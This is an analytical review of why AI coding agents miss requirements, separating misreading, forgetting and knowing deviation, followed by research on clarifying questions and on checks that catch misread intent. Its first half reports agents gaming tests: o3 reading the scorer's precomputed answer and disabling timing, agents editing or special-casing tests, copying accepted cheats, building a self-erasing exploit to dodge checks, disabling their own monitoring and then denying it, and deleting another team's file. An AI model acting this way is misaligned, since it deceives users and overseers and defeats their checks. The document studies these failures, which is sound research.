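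Four tests could help to separate the explanations. In principle, each explanation predicts different results.

| Test | Misread the request | Lost track of it | Deviated knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the requirement before the work | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Ask again after the work | Wrong answer | Wrong or incomplete answer | Right answer |
| Read the recorded reasoning | States the wrong requirement | Stops mentioning the requirement | Mentions the requirement, then breaks it |
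| Make passing the tests less valuable | No change | No change | Fewer deviations |

### Trying and being competent

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a more general version of this distinction. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the assistant believed the person wanted apples. Learning more about the person would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned.

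Misreading a request and losing track of it are failures of competence, so they should become rarer as agents improve. An agent that knowingly deviates from a request isn't trying to fulfill it. More knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent this, and a more capable agent may find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss.

Christiano acknowledges that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI. He also warns against assuming that an AI wants whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people don't simply aim to have as many children as possible.

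Suppose training rewards a coding agent whenever the tests pass, and the agent comes to treat "fix this bug" as "make the tests pass". One could describe the agent as misunderstanding what users want or as trying to do something else. Explaining the difference to the agent gives some evidence about which description is better. If it then fixes the bug properly, the explanation probably gave it information it lacked. If it restates the difference correctly and still games the tests, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation.

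### Asking the agent what the user wanted

If an agent restates the requirement incorrectly before it starts, it has probably misread the request. A correct restatement is less informative, because it may not cover the point that later goes wrong. For example, an agent can correctly write that TSV cells must keep their spaces without mentioning CSV.

Asking the agent to summarize the requirement also affects its work, because it can then refer back to its summary and is less likely to lose track of the requirement. Researchers can avoid this by asking a separate copy of the model, but that shows only what the model can understand from the request, which may differ from what this agent understood while working.

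METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known test in which an agent is questioned after the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the running time properly. The researchers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

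These answers show that o3 could recognise the deviation when asked. They don't quite prove that it had recognised it earlier, since people also notice their own mistakes when asked whether they are sure. The missing evidence is in the program's comments, where o3 described returning the precomputed answer as a "shortcut path" and explained that the program does the real work only when it can't find that answer.

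An agent that defends its shortcut is harder to interpret. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that similar behaviour was what the user intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same difficulty in 2026, in tests where models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within set limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to breaking the rules, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. It could also be an excuse, and the model's answer alone can't show which.

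### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act. To test whether this text reveals cheating, METR and OpenAI ran an automated classifier on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR's staff read the reasoning that the classifier flagged most strongly and found that it discussed cheating, in much the same terms as o3's visible answers.

A model's written reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it to carry out the shortcut. METR (2025) found that when a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had done so. A simple shortcut may need no written reasoning. In AISI's tests, models often broke the rules without discussing it, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke them.

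Even when an agent states its reasoning, it can be unclear whether it misunderstood. In the AISI examples that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, so it clearly deviated knowingly. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. If it really had concluded that the rule didn't apply, that was closer to a misreading, though one that conveniently allowed it to proceed.

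Recorded reasoning can therefore show that an agent knowingly deviated from what was wanted, but it can't rule this out. Since the definition used here requires evidence in the agent's record, any count of knowing deviations is a minimum, and some of the deviations it misses will be counted as misreadings or bugs. METR warns that punishing models whenever a monitor catches them cheating may teach them to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Misreadings would then seem to make up a growing share of failures even if agents knowingly deviated as often as ever.

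Attempts to hide an action are stronger evidence that an agent knew the action was unwanted, because it has little reason to hide something it considers allowed. The newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises 44 incidents that METR documented in 2026, in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. Misreading a request seems unlikely to explain why one agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid checks for changed files.

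### Changing the reward for passing tests

If an agent cheats because it misunderstood the request, changing what it gains by passing the tests shouldn't much affect how often it cheats. To study this kind of cheating, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written request. In one task, a function had to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The correct answer was 2, but the altered test expected 3.

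Some tasks had one altered value like this, and others had two tests that required different results. The main instructions told the agent to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the request, and not to modify the tests or write code just to satisfy them. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly broken its instructions. On tasks from real repositories, GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, passed 76 percent of those with one altered value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests.

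To pass the tests, Claude models mostly edited them. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as counting how many times a test had called a function so that the function could return a different answer on the second call.

The researchers then varied the instructions and gave agents a way to stop. These results are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| What changed | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
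|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short exercises | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, real repositories | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, real repositories | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and alert a person, real repositories | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and alert a person, real repositories | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The 92 percent figure is weak evidence that the agent knew it was deviating from what the user wanted. The loosest instructions asked the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. An agent that favoured the tests might reasonably have taken them as the better guide to the user's intent.

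The strict instructions removed that excuse, yet GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks from real repositories. It had followed nearly the same instructions on 99 percent of the short exercises, so it almost certainly understood them. It may sometimes have lost track of them in the repository tasks, which were longer and more complex. But the option to stop reduced its cheating to 9 percent, which suggests that it could usually recognise the contradiction. The option also served as a reminder, so losing track may still explain some of the cheating.

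Not every pass was necessarily cheating, either. In one task for the astronomy library astropy, the agent was asked to make an error message name a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The altered tests checked for both names. A message that mentioned both would seem to pass, and a user might find it helpful.

Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests, which reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made agents worse at the original tasks. Hiding the tests prevents an agent from tailoring its code to them but doesn't show whether the agent would have done so. It is therefore more useful as a safeguard than as a way to learn what the agent knew.

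#### When warnings fail

In METR's experiments with o3, telling the model not to cheat barely helped. The researchers tested four added instructions on a task about speeding up a program, running each version 20 times. When asked to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Misreading is an implausible explanation, because the added instructions stated exactly what o3 was supposed to avoid.

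The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench may have worked better on short exercises because it described the exact problem the agent would meet and what to do about it. Developers can rarely predict a shortcut that precisely. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore tests whether a warning can also prevent cheating that it doesn't describe. It plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them.

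METR excluded one task from its count of cheating because it couldn't tell whether models were cheating or had forgotten a restriction. The instructions allowed only a few operations from a programming library, and models often used forbidden ones, which could raise their score. One way to find out would be to repeat the restriction just before each edit. If the violations stopped, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

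#### Learning from other agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

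An accepted cheat could change an agent's understanding of the task by suggesting that the people in charge don't mind, but a rejected cheat is direct evidence that the solution is unacceptable. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and in experiments where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. They may have paid more attention to the example than to its label, which would be a failure of competence, but they had the information.

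### Does greater capability cause cheating?

The newest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for models across the full range.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
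|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table don't mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

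Two of the strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least, so greater capability doesn't make cheating inevitable. This doesn't show that capability prevents cheating, because in ImpossibleBench, a year earlier, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend in either direction and concluded that the details of a model's training strongly influence how much it cheats. Training also seems the best explanation for the spread in Gray Swan's results, though the table can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the models.

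Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes cases where the agent may not have known it was departing from what was wanted. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. It may have known the other team was using the file and deleted it anyway, or it may never have checked.

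Because of this spread, two agents that read and program equally well could still differ widely in the share of their failures that come from misreading. Suppose each agent misreads 4 requests in 100 and makes programming mistakes on another 4. If the first also deviates knowingly on 1 request and the second on 20, misreadings account for 44 percent of the first agent's failures but only 14 percent of the second's. Everyday work probably offers fewer tempting shortcuts than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the rates from those scenarios can't be used directly in this calculation.

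Task difficulty may also affect how often agents cheat. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16 percent of successful runs on its hardest tasks. If agents cheat mainly when they can't find an honest solution, more capable agents will cheat less on today's tasks, but people may then give them harder ones.

### Do errors become more systematic?

Running an agent on the same task many times can also help show whether it misunderstood the task. An agent with a settled but wrong interpretation should make the same mistake nearly every time, while careless slips should vary from run to run.

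Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models fail. They divided each model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". On SWE-bench, they recorded which tests each run passed. If an agent passes a test in a fraction *p* of its runs, the error on that test is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. The error-incoherence for that test is therefore *p*.

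| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

If better agents failed mainly by consistently misreading certain requests, most of their remaining errors would be on tests they never pass, and their incoherence would be low.

Hägele and colleagues instead found that incoherence rose as models took more actions, even within a single task. When they divided each task's runs into shorter and longer ones, the longer runs were less consistent, although both groups scored about equally well. This fits slips and lost requirements better than a stable misunderstanding.

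The evidence on model size is mixed, and it comes from multiple-choice questions and an artificial task rather than coding. Larger models' errors became more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest ones, they became less systematic or stayed about the same, though the trend was noisy. The study's models were also much weaker than current ones. The coding results, for example, came from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini.

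How consistently an agent fails doesn't identify the cause, either. A faulty test can fail an agent every time, and an agent can knowingly deviate from a request just as regularly. METR eventually saw o3 cheat in every run of one task. An agent that interprets an ambiguous request differently each time misreads it in some runs, but its errors will look random.

Hägele and colleagues add a qualification that partly supports the original idea. Some bias can come from a training objective that differs from what the designers intended. They think this played little part in their own experiments, but worry that it would become the main source of error where objectives are poorly specified, because greater capability removes the other errors. A very capable agent trained only to pass tests might reliably pass them without meeting the need behind them. It would then appear to have misunderstood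 the requirement, even if it could state the requirement correctly.

### When an agent reads permission into an instruction

Outside experiments, people more often report agents doing too much than tampering with tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts. An automated classifier labelled 43.4 percent as overeagerness and 1.2 percent as test tampering. Users can notice an unwanted change more easily than a rigged test, so the real difference may be smaller.

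In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that overeagerness might explain. During coding tasks, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken a system that monitored them for misbehaviour, and one later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI has no satisfying explanation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*.

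An agent could do this because it believes the instruction covers everything needed to finish the job. Or it could recognise that nobody meant to include the monitoring system, and use the instruction as an excuse. In either case, it might write the same sentence in its notes, such as "the user asked me to remove whatever is blocking this task".

The denial makes concealment more plausible but doesn't prove it, because agents often give false reports of ordinary work too. It would have been more useful to ask the agent beforehand which systems it was allowed to change than to ask it to restate its task. Restating the task might not have helped, since the agent could have repeated a routine instruction correctly without revealing how much it thought the instruction allowed. Rerunning the task with an explicit rule against touching the monitoring would also help. An agent that had only misjudged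 its permission should then leave the monitoring alone. If it weakened the monitoring again, it must have either lost track of the rule or broken it knowingly.

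## Can an agent tell that it should ask?

An agent that is unsure what a request means or permits can ask before it starts. Asking could prevent many requirement failures, including those that careful reading can't. But a question takes somebody's time, and an agent has no reason to ask unless it suspects that something is missing.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of misunderstanding a request. Redoing a wrong build costs *R* minutes, and a question costs *Q* minutes. The agent should ask if

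*pR* > *Q*, or equivalently *p* > *Q*/*R*.

If a question takes 5 minutes and a wrong build wastes 60, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 5/60, or about 8 percent. Guessing wastes 12 minutes on average when the chance of error is 20 percent, and just over one minute when it is 2 percent.

This assumes that the answer always prevents the mistake. If only half of the questions get a useful answer, the threshold doubles to about 17 percent. A question is also more disruptive if the agent asks it halfway through a long job, when the user may be away and the work has to wait.

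The time needed to undo a mistake matters even more. If it would take two working days, a five-minute question is worth asking even if the chance of error is only half a percent. Faster agents make asking less worthwhile on routine work. If redoing a wrong build takes only 20 minutes, the agent should guess unless the chance of error is above 25 percent. Better coding can therefore make it reasonable to accept more misunderstandings, as long as somebody notices them and can easily undo them.

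### Gaps the agent doesn't see

The rule works when the agent has noticed an ambiguity, but it fails for many omissions because the agent's estimate of *p* is wrong. Suppose a company asks for a tool that emails all its customers, and nobody mentions that some have opted out. The request looks complete, so the agent might put the chance of error at 1 percent and expect a loss of 0.6 minutes from guessing. If the real chance is 30 percent, the expected loss is 18 minutes, and guessing is the wrong choice even though the agent applied the rule correctly.

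*AM-Bench* tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions with unclear or missing information. When the request left out a constraint altogether, agents still completed 77.5 percent of runs, and every completed run violated the missing constraint.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced each run where an agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when a constraint was missing. These figures imply that agents asked in about a third of runs with a missing goal and in only 4 or 5 percent of runs with a missing constraint. Agents can finish a job without knowing that one of its steps is forbidden, so a missing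 constraint gives them less reason to ask than a missing goal, without which they can hardly start.

A checklist can help an agent notice some missing information. King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, tested a scaffold that has the agent list what it needs to know for the type of request. For a bug, the list might include the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem. The agent marks every item it can't fill in as unknown, which gives it a reason to ask. But the agent writes the list itself, so it may leave out an unusual requirement, such as the customers who opted out.

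### Detecting the gap

Most experiments on asking remove details from a task and give the complete version to a second language model, which plays the user. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. To test whether agents notice missing details, they gave agents either the full issue or a vague summary and recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. They also varied the instructions. The neutral version said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success.

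| Model | Instructions | Failed to ask about a vague summary | Asked about a full issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Neutral or strong | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |

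A model that asks more questions isn't necessarily better at detecting gaps. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama did so for nearly every issue, whether or not it was complete. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at handling both complete and incomplete issues under the stronger instructions.

These models are old, but the tests were easier than real work in one respect. The summaries lacked the code snippets and error messages that even poor bug reports often contain, so the gaps should have been obvious. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about *Dialogue-SWEBench*, whose designers deliberately removed critical details, whereas SWE-RPG uses requirements that people really left unsaid. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark with artificial gaps, even tells the agent to ask when a request is unclear. Agents probably notice fewer gaps in ordinary requests, where nobody has told them to look.

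### Asking the right question

As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Clar*, earlier benchmarks such as HumanEvalComm and ClarifyCodeBench test whether models ask useful questions about single programming problems. *SWE-Clar* uses whole projects. Its 100 tasks come from Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, which has all the requirements but reveals them only when asked. A second model checks the client's replies for errors. When the agent finishes asking questions, it builds the software without further help.

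Li and colleagues tested two cheaper models with no client, with a client, and with all the requirements supplied at the start.

| Tasks that passed every test | No client | Client to question | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 percent of the gap for Luna and 52 percent for Flash. The main reason it didn't close more seems to be that the agents stopped asking too early. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but across all nine models in the study, they obtained complete information about only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements on average.

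A good question is one the agent can't answer by itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, often right away and often about details that were in the code. By one measure, Qwen obtained only slightly more information.

A question is also useless if every possible answer leads to the same program. *CONTRA* (2026) therefore looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. It builds on a similar idea in ClarifyGPT, which writes several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks about the differences. Comparing programs can reveal an ambiguity the model hadn't noticed, as can translating a requirement into formal logic several times, but both methods miss any assumption that all the versions share.

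### Using the answer

Agents usually understood the information once they had it. After the client fully explained a hidden requirement, the nine models in *SWE-Clar* described it wrongly in only 3 to 6 percent of cases and incompletely in another 2 to 15 percent. Misunderstanding answers therefore did much less damage than failing to ask.

However, an agent can understand an answer and still fail to use it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. In one conversation that King and Flanigan describe, GPT-5 asked a long list of questions, but the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 didn't repeat its unanswered question about how the program should handle improper inputs. It wrote code that ignored such inputs, but the user wanted an error.

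Agents also seem to have trouble changing course once they have started coding. When Li and colleagues repeated their test with agents that could ask questions throughout the work, Luna's success rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. Both models also understood the requirements less well. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client had since told them.

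*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when models had to turn a conversation into a requirements document. Models that were better at asking questions did not necessarily write better documents. Running the models in coding scaffolds improved their questions but not their documents. The benchmark has 341 tasks, covering games, small apps and websites.

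### Do stronger models ask more, ask better or guess better?

Stronger models don't reliably ask clarifying questions more often. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more readily than its predecessor under neutral instructions, but Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at coding, never asked. In *AM-Bench*, the scaffold mattered more than the model. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of the incomplete tasks in the NullClaw scaffold and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. How often an agent asks therefore seems to depend mostly on its training and its scaffold.

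Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result either. With King and Flanigan's checklist scaffold, GPT-5 took about 12 turns per conversation, compared with 8 for the smaller GPT-5-mini, but solved slightly fewer tasks (58.0 percent versus 58.8 percent). GPT-5 did better on the hard tasks and worse on the easy ones, partly because it asked unnecessary questions or didn't follow up on missing details.

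There is better evidence that stronger models end up understanding more. After each agent's conversation with the client, Li and colleagues asked a separate copy of the agent questions about the requirements. They compared the copy's answers with the finished program's test results for 512 requirements. The percentages below, except in the last column, are of all 512.

| Model | Requirements that failed their tests | Failed, but explained correctly | Failed, and explained wrongly or incompletely | Share of failures with a faulty explanation |
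|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.1% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.4% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.2% | 6.1% | 12.1% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 23.2% | 7.8% | 15.4% | 66% |

Failures on requirements that the model explained correctly stayed between 6 and 8 percent for every model, while failures with a faulty explanation fell from 15.4 to 3.5 percent as the models improved. We would expect the opposite if better agents failed mainly by misunderstanding. For the best model, two thirds of the failures were on requirements that it could explain correctly. Luna, for example, explained that a program should reject malformed data, but its code first converted the data to a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one.

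The table doesn't prove what caused each failure. Agents often implemented a requirement correctly after explaining it incompletely, so a faulty explanation didn't necessarily cause the failure that followed it. A failure after a correct explanation may be a bug, or the agent may have lost track of the requirement. These agents also had a client who answered whatever they asked, so the result may not hold when agents work alone.

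It is less clear whether stronger models guess better. On a sample of 50 tasks with no user to answer questions, GPT-5 solved 44 percent and GPT-5-mini 40 percent, a difference of two tasks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 made up for missing details by exploring the code and trying several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder relied on what it had already learned. Some of the good guesses may have been recalled from training data, which could include the public projects the tasks come from.

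### How often do agents ask in real work?

In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Like the rate of pushback, this rate barely changed between January and September 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on 500,000 Claude Code sessions, is more favourable. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

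The two studies cover different users, and they may have counted different things. Anthropic found that 35 percent of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 21 percent were to gather test results or other diagnostic information. Only 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Most of the rest were to get passwords, access or approval.

Even 3 percent isn't obviously too low. The complaints Tang and colleagues counted imply about 1.2 cases of misread intent per 100 developer messages on the command line and about 3.7 in code editors. Developers don't notice every misreading, but both figures are well below the 8 percent threshold in the earlier example. An agent that asked a five-minute question before every step would waste far more time than it saved.

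The agent therefore has to pick out the few risky requests, and how often it asks overall doesn't show whether it does. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A better measure would be how often agents ask questions before starting tasks that developers later have to correct.

### Teaching agents to ask

Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when their code passes tests. If no user is present during training, stopping to ask never earns the reward, but guessing a missing detail might earn it, say, 40 percent of the time. This teaches the agent to guess, even when a real user could answer in a few seconds.

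Adding a simulated user gives the agent a reason to ask, but if there is no penalty for asking, it may learn to ask about everything. The reward has to favour questions that are worth the user's time.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to find out which questions are worth asking. They removed different kinds of information from software issues and measured how often an agent still solved them. Overall, its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Missing error messages and similar details seemed to hurt most, more than missing descriptions of the expected behaviour, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank reliably.

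They also compared questions that could be answered from the original issue with questions that couldn't. A user can probably say what address appears in an error message, but is unlikely to know the internal state of a cache. Asking more questions didn't always help, and sometimes made the results worse by adding irrelevant information.

The researchers then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to write questions for a separate coding agent. The training rewarded relevant, answerable questions and discouraged repetition. With the small model's questions, the agent solved 36.8 percent of the incomplete tasks, about as many as with GPT-5's questions. That was 88 percent of its solve rate with the full issues. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

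This is good evidence that asking can be trained separately from coding. But the simulated user always answered from the original issue, and a real user may know more or less. The small model also asked all its questions before any work began, so the experiment doesn't show whether a coding agent can learn to recognise halfway through a job that it should stop and ask.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but it doesn't report how much the training helped.

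Instructions and scaffolds can also help without any training. With King and Flanigan's checklist scaffold, four models solved an average of 46.9 percent of tasks, compared with 32.9 percent with an ordinary scaffold that also let them message the user. Another scaffold designed for asking questions but without the checklist reached 44.1 percent, so most of the gain came from getting the agents to ask at all.

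### What if users dislike questions or don't know the answer?

Many users would rather not answer questions. Some developers in Tang and colleagues' records told their agents to stop asking for confirmation. Other users can't answer because they haven't decided what they want.

Chen and colleagues tested this with three types of simulated user, based on behaviour in Baumann and colleagues' sessions. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users lasted longer but produced little information. Users who changed their minds often introduced new requirements late, so even an agent that asked good questions at the start would have missed them.

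An agent can get some of the benefit of asking by stating its assumptions and continuing unless the user objects. If reading a one-line assumption takes half a minute and a wrong build wastes an hour, stating it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 1 percent. This only works if the user reads the assumptions, and a long list of trivial ones will probably get little attention.

A specific proposal can also be easier to respond to than an open question. In one of King and Flanigan's examples, a function had to accept either a set or nothing. The agent proposed converting any other collection into a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead, which was the detail the agent needed. An agent in another scaffold asked which types to accept but not what to do with the wrong type, and it handled that case incorrectly.

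Users who don't know what they want may find it easier to react to a quick draft. The developer who asked for pagination and got infinite scroll would probably have spotted the problem in a rough sketch of the page. If looking at a sketch takes two minutes and a wrong build wastes an hour, the agent should show a sketch when the chance of error is above about 3 percent. A draft can also expose an omission that the agent never suspected, because the user compares it with what they had in mind.

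Drafts are less useful for requirements that don't show on the screen. A sketch of the email tool would look right whether or not it excluded customers who had opted out. The agent can instead say what it is about to do, such as "I will email all 12,000 addresses in the customer table". A user who reads this can object, even if the agent didn't know a rule forbade it.

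## Which checks catch code that faithfully does the wrong thing?

An agent that misreads a request without noticing will usually find nothing wrong when it tests its work, because the tests compare the program with the agent's understanding of the request. To catch the mistake, a check needs information from another source, such as the user's answer to a question, another reader's interpretation of the request, or the behaviour of the old program.

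### Why the agent's own tests pass

The agent that misread the OpenRefine request made both CSV and TSV cells always keep their spaces. Its tests cover both formats with the trimming option on and off, and each test imports `" data1 "` and expects `" data1 "` back.

All four tests pass. Together they run every line the agent changed, so coverage (the share of code that tests execute) is 100 percent for the change. More tests of this kind wouldn't help, because coverage doesn't measure whether the expected results are what people want.

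One of OpenRefine's existing tests requires trimming when the option is on, so it fails after the agent's change. But an agent acting on its misreading may treat the test as out of date and rewrite it, as developers often do for good reason when a request changes how a program behaves. A project can catch some misreadings with little effort by having a person review every existing test that the agent changed or deleted. This helps only if an existing test covers the behaviour.

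Tests written separately from the code can miss the problem too. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 short programming tasks that each left one point open, and paired each task with two programs that differed on that point. For example, a request for the volume of a sphere didn't mention negative radii. Given a radius of −2, one program reported an error and the other returned −33.51. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the requests alone, and 42.7 percent of them contained no test that distinguished the two programs. A model that did test the open point would still have had to guess which result the user wanted.

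### Reviewing the requirements

People can check requirements for faults before anybody writes code. According to Jones, formal inspections of requirements find 78 percent of defects on average (range 50 to 90 percent). Acceptance testing, in which customers try the finished program, finds 35 percent (range 15 to 40 percent).

Critics have questioned how Jones obtained such figures, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Inspectors and acceptance testers probably also see different defects. Inspectors look for faults in a document, while acceptance testers see the defects that remain after most other checks, including coding mistakes. Inspection still plausibly finds more, since a reviewer can examine cases that a customer might never try.

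If the two methods worked independently on the same defects, inspectors would miss 22 percent and customers would miss 65 percent of those, leaving about 14 percent undetected. In practice, the share would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to miss a requirement that nobody has thought of.

Somebody has to inspect the agent's plan to catch a misreading of a clear request, because inspecting the request can't prevent one. The plan also has to be specific. Most reviewers of the OpenRefine change would see nothing wrong with "Preserve boundary whitespace on import", but "CSV and TSV cells will keep their spaces even when trimming is on" would probably alarm anyone who uses the trimming option.

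Models can do some of this reviewing, but how well they do it depends on what they review. Mitsui gave a model the requirement, the tests and the finished code for ten tasks, and asked where the code might differ from what the user intended. The model named the point the requirement left open in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the requirement instead, it named the point in all 30. Perhaps the finished code made one reading of the requirement look settled.

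The requirement reviews were also less selective. They listed a median of seven possible problems, and only 17 percent of the listed problems concerned the point Mitsui had deliberately left open. Some of the others may also have been worth settling, but a person would have had to sort through them.

### Confirming concrete examples

A user may find it easier to judge an example than a description. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, a program could keep one copy of each number and return `[1,2,3,4]`, or drop every number that appears more than once and return `[1,3,4]`. A user who sees both results can choose between them in seconds.

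*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that finds such examples automatically. A model writes several programs and several tests from the same request, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user one test and asks whether the expected result is right. It discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer and can repeat this with another test.

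TiCoder chooses the test that divides the programs most evenly, because with an even split, either answer eliminates half of them. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, so a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.11.

In a test of this, 15 programmers from industry and universities had to decide which of several AI-written programs, if any, was correct. They were right 40 percent of the time without TiCoder and 84 percent of the time when they first used it to approve or reject two examples, which didn't take them significantly longer.

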